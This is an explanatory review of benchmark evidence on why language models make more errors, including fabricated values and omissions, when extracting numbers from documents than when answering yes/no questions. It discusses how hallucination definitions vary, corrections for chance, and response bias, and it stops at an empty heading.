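# Why language models hallucinate more when asked for numbers than when asked yes/no questions about a document

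## What counts as a hallucination when a model answers from a document?

Companies and researchers use large language models to extract information from documents, such as sample sizes from clinical trials or loan amounts from credit agreements. An answer that the document does not support is usually called a "hallucination". Models seem to hallucinate more readily when asked for a number than when asked a yes/no question. The apparent size of this difference depends a good deal on what counts as a hallucination, and researchers have not agreed on that.

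To answer a question about a document, a model takes in the document and the question together, as one long input. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the first position in its reply it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the software picks one, adds it to the input, and runs the computation again for the next position. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, write this as a product. If x is the input and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply, then

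p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

The probability of the reply "18 patients" is thus the probability of "18" given the document and the question, times the probability of "patients" given the document, the question and "18". A database query returns the contents of a cell, or nothing if the cell is empty, but a model has no cell to look up. The document shifts the probabilities, often strongly, through what Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes as billions of computations per word. These computations follow strategies that the model learned in training and that no programmer wrote. A reply that the figure is missing is also a string of tokens, and the model produces it only if those tokens get enough probability compared with all the numbers it could give instead.

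### Three questions about one trial report

Suppose the document is this short trial report, invented for the purpose:

> The trial randomised 240 patients with high blood pressure, 120 to the new drug and 120 to placebo. After 12 weeks, systolic pressure had fallen by 11 mmHg in the drug group and by 4 mmHg in the placebo group.

The trial report gives the number of patients randomised, meaning assigned to treatment groups by chance. That number is a present item, which is requested information that the document contains. The report has no information on the number of dropouts, the patients who left before the end, so that number is an absent item.

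A value question, such as "How many patients dropped out?", asks for a specific figure. A presence question, such as "Does the report state how many patients dropped out?", asks whether the document gives a piece of information. A verification question, such as "Did more than 20 patients drop out?", asks whether a claim is true according to the document. Presence and verification questions both take a yes or no answer, but only verification questions are about the trial rather than the document. Existing classifications do not always use these names. *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025), a dataset of questions about computational linguistics papers, includes "quantification" and "verification" among its question types.

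A yes/no question has a finite number of direct answers, whereas a "which" or "what" question may have an indefinite or even infinite number, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* entry. For a model reading documents, the more useful notion is the answer space, the set of answers that would look plausible. A yes/no question has two such answers. The number of dropouts could be any whole number from 0 to 240, and though a reader might doubt 200, dozens of the others would seem plausible. For a price or a laboratory measurement, the answer space often has hundreds of members.

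The question forms also differ in what they presuppose. The encyclopedia entry uses a definition from the logicians Belnap and Steel, in which a question presupposes a statement if that statement must be true for the question to have any correct answer. "How many patients dropped out, according to this report?" presupposes that the report gives a number. The report gives none, so no number is correct, and the reply "the report gives no figure" denies the presupposition. Most theorists call that reply a corrective answer rather than a direct one. The presence question asks whether the report gives a number without presupposing that it does, so "no" is a true and direct answer.

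The correct responses are then as follows, where abstention means declining to answer, for instance by saying that the document does not state the answer.

| Question form | Present item (number randomised) | Absent item (number of dropouts) |
|---|---|---|
| Value question | "How many patients did the trial randomise?" Correct: "240" | "How many patients dropped out?" Correct: abstention, since no number has support |
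| Presence question | "Does the report state how many patients the trial randomised?" Correct: "Yes" | "Does the report state how many patients dropped out?" Correct: "No" |
| Verification question | "Did the trial randomise more than 200 patients?" Correct: "Yes" | "Did more than 20 patients drop out?" Correct: abstention, since neither "yes" nor "no" has support |

The bottom right cell is hard to score. If the instructions allow only "yes" or "no", whoever builds the test has to decide what "no" means. "No" is correct if it means "the document does not support this claim". If it means "the claim is false", it implies that 20 patients or fewer dropped out, and the trial report offers no more evidence for that than for "yes". Answering "0" to the value question is a similar problem, because it claims that no patients dropped out when the report doesn't mention dropouts, though it can be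 mistaken for a way of saying that the report gives no figure.

### Fabrication, misextraction and omission

If a model answers "18" when asked how many patients dropped out, and the document doesn't give that number, the answer is a fabrication. If it answers "120" when asked how many patients the trial randomised, and the document gives 120 as the size of only one group, the answer is a misextraction, which is a wrong answer to a question the document does answer. If it answers the same question with "the report gives no figure", that is an omission, because it reports information in the document as missing. The same answer would be correct for the dropouts, so nobody can score an abstention without knowing what the document contains.

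All of these errors occur in practice. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* (2025) found that the most common error was entering "not specified" for information that the paper did contain. When the model entered something wrong, it had mostly taken it from elsewhere in the paper. For example, it reported the sample at the start of a study as the sample at follow-up, which would hide a trial's dropouts. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for filling structured records from PDF files, separates invented values from omitted ones because an invented value adds false information to later steps, while an omitted one loses true information. A misextracted value does both. It is also harder to catch than most fabrications, because a search of the document will find the value.

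Some values are neither clearly present in a document nor clearly absent from it. If the trial report had also said that 227 patients completed the trial, a reader could subtract to get 13 dropouts, though the number 13 appears nowhere. In *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), human experts had calculated some of the reference values from tables in agricultural papers. By that standard, abstaining on a figure that takes one subtraction is an omission. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a benchmark on Indian prescriptions, has a field for each medicine's active ingredient, which the model has to infer from pharmacological knowledge. The benchmark counts an ingredient as a fabrication only when it is wrong, even though the document never supports it.

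Wrong answers to yes/no questions are also errors. If a report states how many patients were randomised but not how many dropped out, a "yes" to "Does the report state how many patients dropped out?" is a false statement about the document. A "no" to the same question about the number randomised is an omission. A "yes" to "Did more than 20 patients drop out?" meets the definition of a fabrication, since it makes a claim about dropouts without evidence. But none of these looks much like an invention, because a bare "yes" or "no" gives the reader nothing to look for in the document, whereas a reader can look for a figure such as "18" and notice that it is missing. Some researchers do call such errors hallucinations. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025), which covers models that take images as input, uses "omission hallucination" for a wrong "no" to the question of whether there is a spoon in the picture,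 though most people would probably call that a mistake.

### Why published rates do not compare

One disagreement is over whether a hallucination is a false answer or an answer the document doesn't support. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes them as confident, plausible falsehoods. Suppose that a public registry lists 18 dropouts for the invented trial, and that the entry was in the model's training data. The model's answer "18" is then true but has no support in the document. Under the human annotations that Agnimo and colleagues use for supplied texts, it would count as a hallucination. Support is surely the right standard for extraction, where the user wants to know what this document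 contains.

Researchers define even the technical terms differently. Agnimo and colleagues call an answer an "intrinsic" hallucination when the supplied text does not support it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) describes an older usage, in which an "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts the source and an "extrinsic" one adds something nobody can verify. The unsupported "18" is therefore intrinsic under Agnimo and colleagues' definition but extrinsic under the older one.

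Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues would not call "I am not sure, perhaps 18" a hallucination, because the reader can see that the model is unsure. That is reasonable for conversation, but an extraction table usually has no place to record the hedge, so the reader sees only the 18.

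Researchers also disagree about which cells of the table above, and which errors in them, count as hallucinations, and this is the disagreement that matters most for numbers. Lu and colleagues use "hallucination" only for a value where the reference has none, and they call "120" in place of "240" incorrectness. Oddly, their rule also counts a surplus record as hallucinated in every field it fills, even where it repeats real figures. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) extract the same kind of data from medical trials in *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, but they apply the label "hallucinated" to wrong values, wrong units and answers that are too vague. One of their examples is a control group size given as 32 instead of 17, which is a plain misextraction. The experts who checked answers for *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026)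 confirmed 59 answers as "true hallucinations". About two thirds of these were deviations in a numeric threshold or in the strength or logic of a recommendation, and invented content made up a smaller share.

Other measures combine even more kinds of error. *EviBench* (Shan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026), a test on product information from shopping livestreams, counts an output as hallucinated if it answers where it should have abstained, gives a wrong value, or cites a source that was not available. It reports needless abstention as a separate rate. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), which asked models to name academic papers' authors, includes omissions in its main measure. It divides the number of invented and omitted names by the total number of correct, invented and omitted names. If a model gives three of a paper's four authors plus one invented name, the rate is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Counting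 only the invented name among the four supplied gives 25%.

The same set of answers can yield very different hallucination rates, depending on which errors count. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2024 extract data from 36 trial reports. They sorted the errors into missing, incorrect and fabricated data, noting that no standard scheme existed. In the first session, with the basic prompt, ChatGPT-4o made 77 errors in 208 outcome fields: 62 missing values, 11 incorrect ones, 2 fabricated ones and 2 of other kinds. If only fabrications count as hallucinations, the rate is 2 in 208, or about 1%. Adding incorrect values, roughly as Li and colleagues would, raises it to 6%, and adding missing values raises it to 36%.

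That 1% is a share of all outcome fields, including those where the trial report did give the figure and a fabrication, strictly speaking, could not occur. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, computes fabrication only over questions about absent items, either things that appear nowhere in the documents or optional details that a particular document lacks, such as dropouts in the invented trial. On documents totalling about 32,000 tokens, one model in that study, Qwen3 235B, answered 89% of all questions correctly but fabricated answers to 23% of those about absent items. The same model would look much safer on a test with few absent items. Scores can also depend on how a benchmark treats blanks. In a separate benchmark for business documents, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), a model earns credit for leaving a blank field blank, so a form with many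 blanks can raise its score.

These choices affect any comparison between question forms. Suppose a trial report doesn't state the number of dropouts. If a model is asked for the number and invents a figure, such as "18", every definition above that looks for unsupported values will catch the error. But if the model is asked whether the report states the number, the wrong answer is "yes", which a researcher who counts only invented values will miss. The presence question will then look safer than it was.

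## How large is the difference between yes/no and numeric questions?

In studies that compare the two, language models usually do better on yes/no questions than on open ones, by about 6 to 40 percentage points. Most of these studies measure accuracy, which doesn't distinguish fabrications from misextractions and omissions, and most group questions that ask for a value with other open questions.

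One exception is *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*, which counts questions about numbers separately. Ten annotators wrote 900 questions in nine languages about award-winning papers in computational linguistics. Freely available models, most with 7 to 13 billion parameters, answered the questions, and the annotator who wrote each question judged whether the answers contained factual errors. Another model, Google's gemma-3-27b-it, sorted the questions into types from a taxonomy by the psychologists Graesser and Person. The shares below are calculated from the published counts and cover only types with at least 18 answers.

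| Question type | Answers | With factual errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal orientation (what is it for?) | 18 | 4 | 22% |
| Verification (yes or no?) | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| Comparison | 22 | 11 | 50% |
| Instrumental or procedural (how?) | 37 | 20 | 54% |
| Definition | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| Concept completion (who, what, where, when?) | 506 | 360 | 71% |
| Quantification (how many, how much?) | 121 | 92 | 76% |
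| All 15 types that occurred | 877 | 583 | 66% |

The error rate for questions about quantities is 41 points higher than for yes/no questions. This gap is uncertain because there are only 40 yes/no answers, but a standard 95% interval still runs from about 24 to 58 points. Other short factual questions, which ask who, what, where or when, had an error rate of 71%. That is only 5 points lower than for quantities, a difference that chance alone could easily produce in samples of this size. CAP compares each question type with the average for all questions, and only verification and goal orientation stand out, both for having fewer errors. The error rate therefore differs more between checking a statement and producing an answer than between numbers and other short factual answers.

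Even that contrast has an exception, since goal orientation questions are open but had the lowest error rate in the table. Perhaps this is because several descriptions of a purpose can be accepted as correct, while a count has only one right value. But 18 answers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

CAP is also weak evidence about reading, because the models never saw the full papers. The prompt gave the title and authors and sometimes the abstract, while annotators could base a question on anything in the paper. A model that needed a figure from the experiments often had to recall it or guess. Language may explain part of the gap too, because both the mix of question types and the error rates differed between languages. Answers in Italian were mostly correct, while most answers in English and French contained errors. Annotators labelled more than 7,000 answers, but the counts cover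 only 877 cases, roughly one per question, and the paper does not explain how its authors chose them.

### The same fact in several forms

The yes/no questions in CAP may simply have been about easier facts. Asking about the same fact in several forms would rule this out, and *C-FAITH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese benchmark, comes close to doing so. Its creators used a model to draw questions and correct answers from 1,399 documents, mostly encyclopedia articles, and to write three plausible wrong answers to each question. They then turned this material into open questions, single-choice questions that list the correct answer among wrong ones, and true/false questions. Human annotators checked a sample of 300 "correct" answers and agreed with almost 99% of them.

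The table gives the hallucination rates, in percent, for seven of the 16 models.

| Model | Open question | Single choice | True/false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4 | 43.4 | 22.6 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o | 25.2 | 10.4 | 14.3 |
| Doubao-pro-32k | 34.7 | 17.4 | 22.5 |
| moonshot-v1-8k | 44.4 | 25.5 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 29.7 | 17.6 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.3 | 11.6 | 16.7 |

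All seven models did better on true/false questions than on open ones, by 7 to 21 points. This gap is much smaller than the one in CAP, and it is probably a better measure of the effect of question form, since both kinds of question cover largely the same facts. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates themselves are out of date.

Surprisingly, six of the seven models made fewer errors on single-choice questions (the middle column) than on true/false ones, even though random guessing would be wrong three times in four with four options and only half the time with true/false. For GPT-4 the two error rates are practically equal. If a small set of permitted answers were all that helped, the models should have made the fewest errors on true/false questions. Seeing the correct answer next to wrong ones seems to help too, perhaps because the model can compare them. However, the two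 columns do not cover quite the same facts, because Zhang and colleagues dropped single-choice questions whose wrong answers were too alike, and those may have been the harder ones.

C-FAITH sorts errors into six kinds and groups wrong quantities with other false relationships between things as "relation errors", so it doesn't report numeric errors separately. The models were most prone to errors about entities, such as people and books, and about times and places. The test items contain questions and candidate answers but not the source document, so the models apparently answered from memory.

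The gap is wider in *ReactBench* (2026), a more recent benchmark on images. Models answered 19–28% of short-answer questions correctly, 50–65% of multiple-choice questions, and 59–67% of yes/no questions. Accuracy was about 40 points higher on yes/no questions than on short-answer questions, but guessing alone would get half of the yes/no questions right, and the short answers were not specifically numbers.

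A better test would be to give a model a document and ask about each figure with both a numeric and a yes/no question, including some figures that aren't in the document. There seems to be no published study of this kind, and none that reports yes/no and numeric answers separately for inference tasks, in which the model has to work out what a document implies. The evidence from documents therefore has to come from studies that compare different questions about the same texts.

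### Two options or seven

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Chen, Maddali and colleagues, 2026) compared yes/no questions with a question that had seven possible answers. The documents were clinic notes on 100 patients with interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. Twelve models answered ten yes/no questions about each note, such as whether the patient had sarcoidosis. Two of them, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, also placed each patient in one of seven disease categories. The researchers ran every question ten times and scored the answers against the consensus of three specialists.

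The smaller model's accuracy was 97.0% on the yes/no questions and 88.0% on the seven-option classification, and the larger model's was 97.5% and 91.1%. Accuracy was only 9 and 6 points lower on the classification, but errors were about four times as common, rising from 3.0% to 12.0% for the smaller model and from 2.5% to 8.9% for the larger one. The error rate is surely the more useful figure for someone who has to correct the output by hand.

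Part of that increase probably comes from the prompts. A physician refined each yes/no prompt over three to five rounds, adding rules and definitions until GPT-4o answered it perfectly on ten separate notes. The classification prompt reused these rules but was not refined in the same way. The models also tended to answer the classification question with a ranked list of diagnoses. Chen and colleagues counted any list that included "unclassifiable" as that category and otherwise took the first diagnosis, so a model could lose a point because of the order of its list.

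Accuracy also varied widely among the yes/no questions. Almost every model was nearly perfect on sarcoidosis, which doctors generally confirm by biopsy and record clearly. Accuracy was generally between 80% and 90% on whether the patient's breathing symptoms had got worse, because a note might mention more coughing in one section and call the patient stable in another. This difference of 10 to 20 points between two yes/no questions is larger than the difference between questions with two options and questions with seven.

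Comparing accuracy per question may also be unfair, because a seven-way classification gives the user more information than a single yes or no. A researcher could get the same information by asking a yes/no question about each category. If the larger model answered each of the seven questions with 97.5% accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would get all seven right for only about 84% of patients, compared with the 91.1% it achieved with one question. Real errors would overlap, so 84% is probably too low. Still, the per-question advantage of yes/no questions can shrink or vanish when the user needs several of them to learn one thing, and a number with hundreds of plausible values would take more questions than a diagnosis with seven.

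However, none of the answers in this study were numbers. The study is evidence that more answer options are associated with more errors, but applying this finding to numeric questions requires assuming that a large range of possible answers works like a long list of categories.

### Names, numbers and calculations

An older study of ecological reports appears to show that numbers are much harder than words. In *Testing the reliability of an AI-based large language model*, Gougherty and Clipp (2024) gave an early Google model, text-bison-001, 100 short reports of tree diseases appearing in new places or on new hosts. In a single prompt, they asked for the pathogen, the host, the percentage of hosts infected, the year, the location, the country and the coordinates, with "NA" for anything missing. The model's answers matched a human reviewer's for all the countries, 98.1% of the pathogens and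 91.7% of the hosts, but for only 72.1% of the years and 23.8% of the infection percentages.

That last figure is low almost entirely because the model filled in percentages that the reports didn't give. The comparison covered 147 cases, since some reports involved several hosts or places. In 95 of them the model gave a percentage where the report had none, and it correctly wrote "NA" in only 10. In 53 of the 100 reports it put the infection rate at 100% without support in the text. Where the reviewer did find a percentage, the model copied it correctly 25 times out of 26. The model had little opportunity to invent a country, because a report of a disease in a new place will nearly always name one. Accuracy for countries therefore mostly measures whether the model can find information, while accuracy for percentages also measures whether it leaves a field empty when the information is missing.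 Roig's separate score for absent items avoids confusing the two.

The model supplied coordinates for 70 locations whose reports gave none. Of these, 98.6% fell in the right country, though three sets were in bodies of water. Gougherty and Clipp had not expected this and thought it added significant value. But the coordinates were fabrications if answers must be supported by the document, and nobody could tell how precise they were. Text-bison-001 is a poor guide to current models, but the study is still a clear example of a low score for numbers that has little to do with how well the model reads them.

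When the document states the figure, numeric questions can be as easy as yes/no ones. *Using large language models to extract information from pediatric clinical reports* (Danhauser, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on both kinds of question about the same 100 fictitious German doctors' letters. Each prompt included four other letters with the correct answers as examples. The four best models overall scored as follows, out of 100.

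| Item | Type of answer | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | Number, stated in the letter | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Age in completed years | Number, calculated | 100 | 97.9 | 95.9 | 94.1 |
| Age in completed months | Number, calculated | 72.5 | 53.1 | 37.9 | 53.2 |
| Genetic disorder | Yes/no | 97.0 | 100 | 99.1 | 97.0 |
| Infectious disease | Yes/no | 100 | 96.1 | 100 | 96.0 |
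| Eligible for a study | Yes/no | 95.1 | 87.2 | 81.1 | 89.0 |

All four models gave every body weight correctly, and none did better on any yes/no question. They had trouble with arithmetic. Age in years and age in months are both whole numbers calculated from the same two dates, but the best score was 100 for years and 72.5 for months.

A yes/no question can also require an unstated calculation. Children were eligible for the hypothetical study if they were between 2 and 5 years old and had been admitted with a proven or probable infection. Llama-3.1-70B scored 95.9 on age in years and 100 on infection, but only 81.1 when asked directly about eligibility. The score rose to 97.5 when Danhauser and colleagues applied a fixed rule to the model's separate answers on age and infection. In this case, asking for the number first worked better than asking directly for a yes or no.

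The rows are only roughly comparable because the scores for numbers are percentages of exact answers, while those for yes/no questions are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's "yes" answers that were right with the share of true cases it found. The yes/no questions also required some medical knowledge, such as that viral pneumonia is an infectious disease, whereas the weight only had to be copied. Because the letters stated the weight, the results don't show whether the models would make one up if it were missing. They do show that models from 2024 could reliably report a number stated in the text.

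Accuracy on dates varies even more. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (2026) describes a system that fills in forms from the notes of radiotherapy patients. On the documents its developers used to write the prompts, the system got the planned start date right 98% of the time. It got the date of a three-month follow-up assessment, which used the ECOG scale to rate how well patients manage daily activities, right only 17% of the time. Both answers are dates, so the 81-point difference must come from something other than the type of answer, such as how the notes record the two events or how the form defines them.

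Researchers who build extraction tools nevertheless report problems with numbers. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 117 publications on extracting data from clinical studies, 17 of which used large language models. It lists numerical data among the reported causes of hallucination, along with missing information, implied information and complex descriptions, and mentions models that made up numbers of participants. It also describes numbers as ambiguous, because a figure in a trial report may be the total number of participants, the number in one group, or part of a result.

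The review is useful, but it gives no error rates for numeric and yes/no questions. The causes it lists also overlap. If a model invents the number of participants for a report that doesn't give one, the error involves both numerical data and missing information, and we can't tell from the list which one mattered. The review covers publications up to August 2024, so it describes an earlier generation of models.

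### When models leave numbers out or get other facts wrong

A model that has difficulty with a numeric question may return nothing instead of making up an answer, so more difficulty does not necessarily mean more hallucinations. Li and colleagues had three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash and Grok-3, extract data from 58 trial reports for meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. They instructed the models to give factual answers, without inference or estimation, and to name the section of the report that each value came from.

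Numbers were the hardest part. Recall, the share of the reference values that a model found, ranged from 0.21 to 0.76 for statistical results, depending on the model and the prompt. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.78 for assessments of a trial's quality, such as whether it was blinded, which are closer to yes/no questions. But 87.8% of all the errors in the study were missing values, and only 10.3% were wrong values. The rest were vague answers and wrong units. On these figures, a user who asks for a long list of statistics should expect missing values far more often than wrong ones.

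Some of those gaps came from the prompt. When Li and colleagues told the models which outcomes mattered in the relevant medical field, recall rose by an average of 14.8% across all kinds of data, while precision, the share of extracted values that were correct, fell by only 0.8%. The models could evidently find many of the values they had left out.

In most of Li and colleagues' six sets of trials, Gemini had the best recall of the three models for statistics, but statistics were still the hardest category overall. In their discussion, they also describe structured numerical fields as easier for models like Gemini, but their results support the narrower claim that Gemini had less trouble with numbers than the other two models did.

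The study does not show how often models fabricate values. Its reference data contained only the measurements that the published meta-analyses had used, so it mainly tested values that were present in the documents, and none of its error categories counts fabrications separately. In the tree disease reports, the infection percentages were mostly absent, and most of the errors were fabrications. The two studies also used different models, but the share of absent values alone could make the main error on numeric questions appear to be omission in one study and fabrication in the other.

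Without a document, models can get other kinds of facts wrong more often than quantities. In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B about 2,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and counted every incorrect answer as a hallucination. In English, GPT-4o got 22.4% of the facts wrong overall. Its error rate was 16.5% for quantities, compared with 34.2% for dates and times and 31.7% for relations, such as who is married to whom. Only geographic facts had a lower rate, at 12.8%. The models declined to answer fewer than 3% of the questions, so frequent abstention can't explain the low rate for quantities.

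GPT-4o got dates wrong twice as often as quantities, even though dates are also figures and have at least as many possible answers as many quantities do. It got relations, whose answers are mostly names, wrong nearly as often as dates. These error rates measure what a model remembers, and a model relies much less on memory when the document is in its input. But the rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that numeric answers are inherently the kind models are most likely to get wrong.

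## How much of the difference comes from chance and scoring?

A model that ignores a document will still get many yes/no questions about it right, because it has only two answers to choose from, but it will get almost no numbers right. Lucky guesses could therefore account for part of the gap and make yes/no questions look safer than they are.

### Guessing about 100 reports

Suppose that 40 of 100 trial reports state a dropout rate. A model that reads none of them and always answers "no" to "Does the report state the dropout rate?" is right about the other 60. If the same model has to give a percentage and always answers "12%", it is right only where the stated rate happens to be 12%, perhaps in two reports. Its answers for the other 38 reports that state a rate are misextractions, and its answers for the 60 that don't are fabrications.

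A verification question such as "Was the dropout rate above 10%?" has an answer only for the 40 reports that state the rate. A model that answers by coin flip will be right for about half of them.

| Question | Answer given without reading | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence, 100 reports | Always "no" | 60 | 40 omissions |
| Verification, 40 reports | Coin flip | about 20 | about 20 |
| Value, 100 reports | Always "12%" | about 2 | 60 fabrications, about 38 misextractions |
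| Value, 100 reports | Always "not stated" | 60 | 40 omissions |

The model has equally little information in every row, but its error rate ranges from 40% to 98%. Value questions don't have to produce so many errors. In the last row, where the model may abstain, it can score 60 on the value question without reading the document, just as it can on the presence question.

### Correcting for chance

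The usual remedy is to rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect performance scores 1. If a is the accuracy and b is the accuracy expected from chance, then

corrected score = (a − b) / (1 − b).

Researchers choose b in different ways. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) sets b to the accuracy of the best constant answer, which is 60% for the presence question above. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% for two options and 20% for five. The two methods give the same b for yes/no questions when "yes" and "no" are correct equally often.

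Suppose a model gets 80% of balanced yes/no questions right, where guessing works half the time, and 60% of numeric questions, where guessing almost never works. Corrected for chance, its scores are (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60 and (0.60 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.60, so the 20-point gap disappears. A model that could answer 60% of each type and guessed on the rest would get these accuracies on average.

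Correcting for chance has a similar effect on the results from C-FAITH, the Chinese benchmark. The table adjusts the error rates given earlier, assuming that guessing gets 0% of open questions, 25% of single-choice questions and 50% of true/false questions right.

| Model | Open question | Single choice | True/false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
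| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Doubao-pro-32k | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| moonshot-v1-8k | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

(For GPT-3.5 on open questions, Zhang and colleagues print an error rate of 45.7% in one table and 54.3% in another. Only 54.3% fits their overall average, so the correction starts from that.)

After the correction, all seven models do worse on true/false questions than on open ones. This assumes that half of the statements are true, which seems likely because there are exactly twice as many true/false items as open questions. Single-choice questions mostly keep their advantage, which is 6 to 13 points for six of the seven models.

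Correcting for chance shrinks other large gaps too. On ReactBench, the image benchmark, it turns yes/no accuracy of 59–67% into a score of 0.18–0.34, which overlaps with the 19–28% accuracy on short answers. The same correction would reduce the 41-point gap in *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* to about 6 points if "yes" and "no" were correct equally often there.

But chance does not always account for the whole gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked models about the same facts in both forms, including the final scores of NBA basketball games. For games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones, for an average of 84%. That corrects to 0.68, against 0.50 for producing the score, so chance explains roughly half of the 34-point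 gap. The remaining 18 points are more than sampling error would easily produce. (Davidson and colleagues' own correction subtracts b without dividing by 1 − b. A perfect verifier then scores only 0.5, which makes the result hard to compare with accuracy on open questions.)

This is probably the most relevant of these comparisons, since the answers are numbers and the facts are the same in both forms, but GPT 5.4 had to answer from memory. The result also depends on how plausible the false scores were, because a model can reject an absurd score without knowing the right one.

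### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

Models don't guess like coins. Many have a response bias, a standing lean towards "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Signal detection theory separates this lean from the ability to tell two kinds of case apart, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to language models. For a presence question, let H be the share of present items for which the model answers "yes", and F the share of absent items for which it does. Then

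d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes present from absent items better. A positive c means that it is reluctant to say "yes", and a negative c that it says "yes" too readily.

Suppose one model answers "yes" for 84% of present items and 16% of absent ones, and another for 98% and 52%. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they are about equally good at telling present items from absent ones. But the second is biased toward "yes", with a c of about −1 compared with 0 for the first. On the 100 reports, the first would be right about 84 times and the second about 68 times. The second would also say that about 31 of the 60 reports without a dropout rate contain one, compared with about 10 for the first.

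In C-FAITH, most of the 16 models leaned towards "yes", meaning they were more likely to accept a false statement than to reject a true one. Even GPT-4 clearly did this, though a few models, such as Llama-3.1-70B, did not. Zhang and colleagues call the first error a "false negative" and the second a "false positive" because they treat hallucination as the thing to detect; the names would swap if "yes" were the positive answer. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found a much stronger lean in models that judged feedback on 366 incorrect student programs. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

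Other studies found the opposite bias, toward "no". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models passages from legal documents and compared neutral questions, such as whether a clause was "valid" or "void", with yes/no versions, such as "Is this clause valid?". In English, the yes/no wording raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" itself, but the results don't fully support this. When asked whether they disagreed with a statement, so that "no" meant agreement, all five models said "no" less often than their neutral answers implied. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar shift for value statements, which models supported 74.5% of the time on a continuous scale but only 60.7% when they had to answer yes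 or no.

A lean towards one answer can make a model score below its ability. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on balanced yes/no questions and found a moderate lean towards "no" in all of them. They estimated each model's average log-probability for "yes" and for "no" from 100 sample questions, then subtracted these averages before choosing an answer. On short reading-comprehension questions, this raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 59% to about 88%. The version trained to follow instructions started at 87% and gained only 2 points. So a poor corrected score on yes/no questions, like those in C-FAITH, may partly reflect a lean that a simple adjustment could remove.

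Whether a model leans towards "yes" or "no" depends on the model as well as the wording. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on inferences such as whether something that is probable must also be certain. They measured accuracy separately on questions whose answer was "yes" and those whose answer was "no", and called the lower of the two the model's "competence floor". A model that always gives the same answer would score 0, and one that answers by coin flip would score 0.5. The small model Qwen3-0.6B had 54.8% overall accuracy but a floor of only 0.095, because it nearly always said "yes". Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini leaned towards "no", and only nine models had a floor above 0.5. Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, and many of their questions contained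 negations, so models would probably lean less on a plain question about a document. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also found widespread biases in ten frontier models, and these differed from model to model.

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) found in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* that four models were most biased towards answering "no" when they lacked the relevant knowledge. Giving the models a text that contained the answer reduced this bias but didn't remove it. In extraction, a bias towards "no" makes a model omit items that are in the document, while a bias towards "yes" makes it report items that aren't. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these errors, and a model biased towards "no" will score well on any test where most items are absent.

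### What a fair comparison would require

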